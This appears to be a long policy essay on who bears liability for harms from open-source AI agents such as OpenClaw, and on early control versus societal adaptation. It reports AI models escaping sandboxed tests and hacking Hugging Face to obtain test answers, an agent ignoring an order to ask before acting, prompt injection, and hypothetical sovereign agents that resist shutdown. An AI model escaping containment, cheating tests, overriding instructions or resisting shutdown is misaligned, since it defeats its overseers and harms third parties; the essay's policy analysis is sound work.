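Tornado Cash's developers could still be prosecuted even though its code was safe from sanctions. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial on those charges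 will start on 26 April 2027, and that Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending in August.

Lawyers for Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, argue that working on a mixer that never held its users' money was lawful, while prosecutors claim that he profited from money laundering (yyctrader, in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). The prosecution relied heavily on the business around the mixer's smart contracts, including the website many customers used to reach them. A Dutch court went further in 2024 and convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering itself, a verdict he appealed.

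The DeFi Education Fund warns that Storm's conviction would let the government "prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". That warning seems too broad, because the jury had to find that Storm conspired to run a business, which takes more than publishing code. But developers who publish code often also maintain a website for the project and earn money from it, so they may not know when their work counts as running a business. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

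The appeals court's decision would give OpenClaw's foundation little protection, because it interprets a sanctions law and depends on nobody being able to control the contracts. But the foundation still publishes new versions, chooses the defaults and runs ClawHub. As in the Grokster case, a court would probably care more about what the developers did around the code than about the code itself. Someone who published a fork and then abandoned it would have a better claim to have lost control.

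Storm was convicted of a crime specific to moving money, whereas the neighbour would be suing over carelessness, so the conviction does not show that OpenClaw's authors would be liable for the neighbour's loss either. Neither case settles how much care a free program's author owes to strangers.

### The skill's author and the host

The skill's author made the most direct mistake in the example, but EU law requires little of them. Free and open-source tools are largely exempt from the AI Act's duties to share information with other suppliers. DATUREX's *Recital 89* reproduces the passage in which lawmakers only encourage developers of these tools to document their work. The Product Liability Directive would also exclude a skill that someone shared as a hobby.

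Even a paid skill might fall outside the directive if it consists only of written instructions, because the directive covers software but not information such as the contents of an e-book. A skill in plain English is text, like an e-book, but an agent can act on it. Courts have not yet decided whether such a skill counts as software or information.

The neighbour could still sue the author for negligence, or for deliberate harm if the skill was malicious. But the author would be hard to find, because publishing on ClawHub took little more than a GitHub account. American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, and EU law protects them until they learn that the material is illegal. The registry would therefore be hard to hold liable unless somebody had already reported the skill.

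The host has similar protection if it only rents out the server. In the EU, it must act once it learns it is storing something illegal, so the neighbour could at least get the doctor's letter taken down. The host does not become a deployer just because a customer's agent uses its machines.

A host that sells a ready-made agent under its own name has far more responsibility. It is a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, even if the agent's code is free. If the hobbyist had bought a managed service such as Moonshot's Kimi Claw, the neighbour could have sued the company that sold it.

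### The model company

The AI Act's duties for companies that supply general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with the most capable models must also look for systemic risks, meaning those that could affect the whole EU market or society. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice for these companies includes testing models as part of agents with tools. Such testing may make the models safer for everyone, but the loss of one family's photographs is too small a harm to count as a systemic risk.

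The Product Liability Directive is more useful to the neighbour because it covers software that people use over the internet. To win, the neighbour would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be difficult if the model followed the skill's instructions. The claim would be stronger if the model had ignored an order to ask before acting, as Summer Yue's agent did, or had obeyed instructions an attacker had hidden in an email.

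American law is less settled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim to proceed against the makers of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the death of a teenager who had used it. That early ruling concerned a company's own app, but a model company whose customer connected the model to someone else's framework could argue that it did not design the product that caused the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

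### Should the user or the model company pay?

The best reason to hold users liable is that they choose the agent's permissions. Only the hobbyist knew that the folder belonged to a neighbour and could have asked whether copies existed. If hobbyists had to pay for this kind of accident, they would have a reason to make backups and limit what their agents can reach. A rule that made only companies pay would encourage people to give agents broad access without taking these precautions.

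But a hobbyist may not have enough money to pay for serious harm, and some home insurance policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. An anonymous user may be impossible to find, as nearly happened in Shambaugh's case. If the user lives abroad, the neighbour may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which could easily cost more than the loss.

The neighbour would also find the claim hard to prove, because the records of what the agent read and did are on the hobbyist's own disk, and the hobbyist may delete them. Even with complete records, the neighbour might need an expert to work out whether the skill, the model or the framework caused the harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive has easier rules of proof, but they do not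 help in a claim against a private user.

Many users also lack the skill to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That was the hobbyist in the case of the shared folder, but it is the developer when a default is unsafe. If each of 500,000 copies carried an expected loss of $10 a year, a safer default that prevented half of it would save $2.5 million a year. An individual user would have no reason to spend more than $5 a year on the same protection.

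Under Calabresi's argument, the framework's maintainers would be responsible for its default settings, but they may have little money, and EU law largely protects them from claims. Model companies are easier to find and can afford to pay. They can also train models to resist planted instructions, and spread the cost of accidents across all their customers through slightly higher prices. Having to pay when its model ignored an explicit instruction would give a company a stronger reason to fix that fault than a hobbyist could.

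However, making model companies pay for everything would be a mistake. They cannot see whether a neighbour agreed to a deletion, so they might refuse many harmless requests to avoid the harmful ones. Users could also switch to companies that are harder to sue. Many already use Chinese models, and an American or European judgment may be difficult to enforce against their developers. If liability covered only hosted models, some users would move to open-weight models on their own machines, and the neighbour could then claim only from the user.

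Dividing liability according to what each party controls makes more sense. The user should answer for the access they gave the agent, the model company for faults in its model, and a host for the settings of an agent it sells. The neighbour would not have to work out everyone's exact share in advance. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, someone with a claim against several companies can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves.

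The neighbour could still end up with nothing if the hobbyist had no money and the model worked as intended. For road accidents, many countries address this problem by requiring drivers to buy insurance and running a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. They can do so because cars have number plates and owners must register them. Nobody has a comparable register of people who run OpenClaw, so it is hard to see whom a government could require to buy insurance or pay into a fund, apart from the companies that sell models and hosting.

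## If release cannot be undone, should control come earlier or should society adapt?

Compulsory insurance needs an owner to buy it, but some people are experimenting with agents that could run without an owner. Such an agent would earn money to pay for its own model and hosting, and would keep running even if nobody wanted it anymore. OpenClaw is far from this, because its agents stop working when their owners stop paying the bills. But an agent with no responsible owner is the hardest case for control after release, since there would be nobody to warn, sue or persuade to install an update.

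### Sovereign agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. It presents them as a near-term possibility, but states that today's agents typically depend on a person for computing power and tools.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on the same idea in the autumn, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. According to Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026), the report argues that the next big risk is agents that never stop, not agents that go rogue on a task.

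*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog, defines the report's terms. A persistent agent runs outside human control but has a fixed goal, so it could in principle finish. A sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. At a minimum it can keep itself running and change its own goals, and a more advanced one could also gather resources, multiply and resist shutdown. The blog is a weak source for the report's exact wording, but its account of the evidence agrees with the opening of the executive summary, which CNAS (2026) reproduces.

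That evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all admitted that some of their agents had broken out during tests of hacking ability. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by an autonomous agent system. Five days later, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

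These agents were cheating, not trying to survive. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged OpenAI's machines.

Agents that fund themselves also exist on a small scale. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade or sell analysis, keep the income in a cryptocurrency wallet and spend it on the computing they need. The project Spore.fun has run such agents since 2024, and only some survived in the market.

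Nobody seems to have reported an agent that has an income, the hacking skill of OpenAI's models and the aim of keeping itself running, so this combination is a projection. According to Hermes, CNAS expects sovereign agents to become possible soon, if they aren't already.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy, because an administrator can still shut down the server it runs on. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, are more worried about decentralised infrastructure, where an agent may inherit the infrastructure's resistance to being overridden and responsibility for the agent becomes diffuse.

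A person is usually still involved. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an arrangement in which someone holds the owner's keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the profit. That person may be hard to find, but a court could treat them much like any other user. The agent is left without a responsible owner only when that person dies, loses interest or deliberately gives up control.

According to Hermes, CNAS recommends that AI companies test for these abilities, that lawmakers require incident reports, and that developers build isolated test sites and ways to shut agents down. It also wants Congress to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm, and it wants a public-private body to coordinate the response. Most of these measures would be useful even if no sovereign agent ever appeared, since ordinary agents already steal passwords.

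### Tests and limits before release

On the Lawfare podcast, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that technologies have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". This is Collingridge's dilemma. Zittrain would put the effort into the early phase, because repairing the damage later is much harder.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose the strictest form of early control. They argue that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent, so full autonomy is the most dangerous. Such a ban would be difficult to apply to OpenClaw, because the owner can quickly switch the same copy between requiring approval for every command and running all night unsupervised.

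A less drastic option is to require developers to test the model. The developer gives it tasks in an isolated environment and checks, for example, whether it can break into computers or whether it obeys instructions planted in a web page. Before testing, the developer decides which results would lead it to add safeguards or withhold the model.

OpenAI has a policy like this, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, the company announced that its model Astra might be the first to reach the framework's "critical" level for hacking. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation* reports that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, and that its chief executive expected a safe release to take longer. A test can therefore delay a commercially valuable model. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and judged the result itself. Csernatoni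 (2026) complains in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that AI companies keep considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which outsiders may examine them.

Even testing a model before release can come too late to prevent harm. Hugging Face was attacked during a test of hacking ability that involved two models, one of them unreleased. To cover such cases, security duties would have to begin when a company first runs a model rather than when it first sells one. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no federal rule requires American companies to report on their internal models. A voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 covers models before a planned release, and IAPS proposes extending it to begin when a company starts using a model internally.

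Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But two recent graduates had published their own full-size version in August, so staging delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

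A company that hosts its model can start with a few customers and withdraw access if something goes wrong. A staged release of open weights works only if every early recipient keeps the files private. Meta tried this with LLaMA, and the files leaked after a week.

Limits can apply to an agent's actions as well as to its model. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes that a qualified professional approve any agent's recommendation that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. A hospital could enforce this on its own systems, though nobody could enforce it on a hobbyist's computer. A bank could still refuse a large transfer until a person confirmed it, whatever software sent the request.

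### Why hobbyists' code has no gate

Rules could in theory make developers of agent frameworks meet security standards before publishing, such as requiring a login and running commands in a sandbox by default. That would have prevented some of OpenClaw's early problems, but it is hard to find a point at which to check compliance.

Steinberger published OpenClaw by uploading it, as anyone can. GitHub reported about 121 million new repositories in 2025, or roughly 330,000 a day. If an automatic filter picked out one in a thousand as a possible agent framework, reviewers would still have to examine 330 a day, very few of which anyone would ever use. In November 2025, OpenClaw looked much like the rest. A rule that applied only after a project became popular would be easier to run, but by then thousands of people would have copies.

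A gate would also have to work in many countries. Steinberger is Austrian, GitHub is American, and many of the people who adapted OpenClaw are Chinese. If one country required a licence, a developer could publish from another, and users could download the code from there.

In the United States, such a gate might also be unconstitutional. In the 1990s, federal export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, would have needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication.

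*Bernstein v. United States* did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

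A law that required everyone to get permission before publishing agent code would face a serious legal challenge. A narrow law against code with a specific harmful function would have a better chance, but it might not cover OpenClaw, whose main functions are lawful and useful. Model weights are a harder case because people cannot read them as they read source code, and American courts do not seem to have ruled on them.

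All this shifts the burden of early control to model developers. They are far fewer than hobbyists, they need large amounts of computing power, and most are companies that regulators can locate. A safer model also helps every framework that uses it. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to resist prompt injection as well as the leading American models did, people running agents on it would have been safer without changing any settings.

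Governments have less power over foreign developers of open-weight models, but they could forbid domestic hosts from offering a model that failed its tests. For a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few people can run at home, this would deter most users.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and three colleagues describe adaptation as an alternative in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They observe that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent, does not require recalling anything.

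The framework sorts interventions by the stage at which they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage once the first harm has occurred. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but it also applies to a more ordinary danger for agents, the takeover of many accounts at once.

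Suppose a criminal publishes a skill that steals access tokens, and it reaches 100,000 agents. One in ten loses control of an account, at an average cost of $500, for a total of $5 million. The table gives invented but plausible effects for one measure at each stage.

| Stage | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The registry limits how fast new accounts can publish skills | The skill reaches 70,000 agents instead of 100,000 |
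| Defend | The mail provider asks the owner to confirm unusual actions | One agent in 20 loses an account instead of one in ten |
| Remedy | The provider cancels stolen tokens and restores deleted mail | Each loss costs $250 instead of $500 |

The total falls to $875,000 (70,000 × 0.05 × $250), less than a fifth of the original, although no single measure more than halves the problem. The calculation assumes that the defences work equally well on the agents the skill still reaches. But the criminals who get past a registry's limits may be more skilful and also better at imitating an owner's normal behaviour.

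Some defences have a measured effect. In 2021 Google switched on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, for more than 150 million people. The following February it reported that compromised accounts among those users had fallen by half. This suggests that a default can protect people who would never have changed the setting themselves. Two-step verification would help an OpenClaw owner less, because the owner passes the check once and the agent then keeps a token that works without it. Token theft calls for different defences, such as permissions that expire quickly or that let an agent read mail but not delete it.

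Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Assessing the risks of agents is already difficult, because a mail provider deciding which permissions to restrict has no count of stolen tokens or mistaken deletions.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are one way to fill that gap, and the summer's events give some evidence that they help. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic investigated its own models and found that several had earlier escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked into companies. Meta's disclosure came later. So at least one company had missed serious incidents until another company's report prompted it to look.

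Data breaches provide better evidence. American states passed laws at different times requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had leaked, so researchers could compare states with and without such laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is small, perhaps because people who receive a notice still have to act on it.

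Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The California law requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

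None of this covers the owner whose agent deletes a neighbour's photographs. The owner might not want to report it either, since the report could help the neighbour sue. Aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. OpenClaw's foundation could collect confidential reports without any new law, though it could not promise owners protection from a lawsuit.

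### Who acts in an emergency?

Reports are too slow when an agent is already doing damage. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends developing emergency protocols in advance, because failures of advanced models could spread through essential services.

Two members of Congress, Lieu and Moran, want the US Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a company to shut down an out-of-control model, according to DW. In July, using that authority would have required knowing which company to call. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Once the source was known, a shutdown order would have had a clear recipient and effect, but it would have neither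 for an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines.

Hugging Face limited the damage without any such power. CNAS (2026) reports that the models reached only limited internal datasets and service credentials, and that the company cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the flaws and told the police. It could do this because it had people watching its systems, which few hobbyists have.

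The body that CNAS reportedly wants would be modelled on the Conficker Working Group. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and from late 2008 it infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to take over the addresses its author needed to send it orders. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reviews the effort's lessons. The working group largely kept the author from using the infected machines, but it could not get their owners to clean them, and millions stayed infected.

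The response to Conficker is a good precedent for agents because of both its success and its failure. Companies that normally compete worked together, and they succeeded at a point that a few organisations controlled. They failed where success depended on millions of owners, and OpenClaw's maintainers also depend on owners when they publish a fix. A sovereign agent might also be harder to cut off than Conficker, since it would not need orders from anyone.

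### Entrenchment and delay

Early control could strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. If every model needed an assessment costing $1 million, a large company could easily pay, while a university or a small open-source group might give up on releasing one. Users would then have fewer models to choose from and less protection when a supplier changed its terms, as Google and Anthropic did to OpenClaw's users. They could also be unable to keep their data away from model companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want Europe to depend less on American frontier models, which would be harder if only the richest developers could afford to release a model.

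Supporters of early control can answer that the duty should apply only to the most capable models. Training such a model costs so much that testing adds little to the total, and a public body could pay to test open models. Judging each model by its marginal risk would also allow the release of harmless ones. This answers most of the objection for now, but the answer weakens as training gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold will either cover small developers or, if it is based on computing power, miss capable models trained with less of it.

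Adaptation has a different weakness, which is that people usually adapt after they have been hurt. That is tolerable for a deleted inbox, which a provider can often restore, but not for an attack that kills people. Martin, in *control ownership perspective*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After the British government disclosed incidents of its own, Whitehouse warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

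Defenders of adaptation reply that society can do much of the adapting before harm occurs. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks from language models. Backups and narrow permissions protect people from human thieves and careless agents as well as from future models. They still work if an early control fails, as Meta's did with LLaMA.

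This reply is convincing for account theft but much less so for sudden, irreversible harm, where there may be only one chance to defend. For those dangers, testing and holding back a model are worth considerable inconvenience, even if the delay is short. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to such controls, not a replacement.

The delay before open-weight models catch up also has to be long enough for people to adapt. The best open-weight models are only two to six months behind closed ones, so a mail provider that needs a year to redesign its permissions cannot wait for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before starting.
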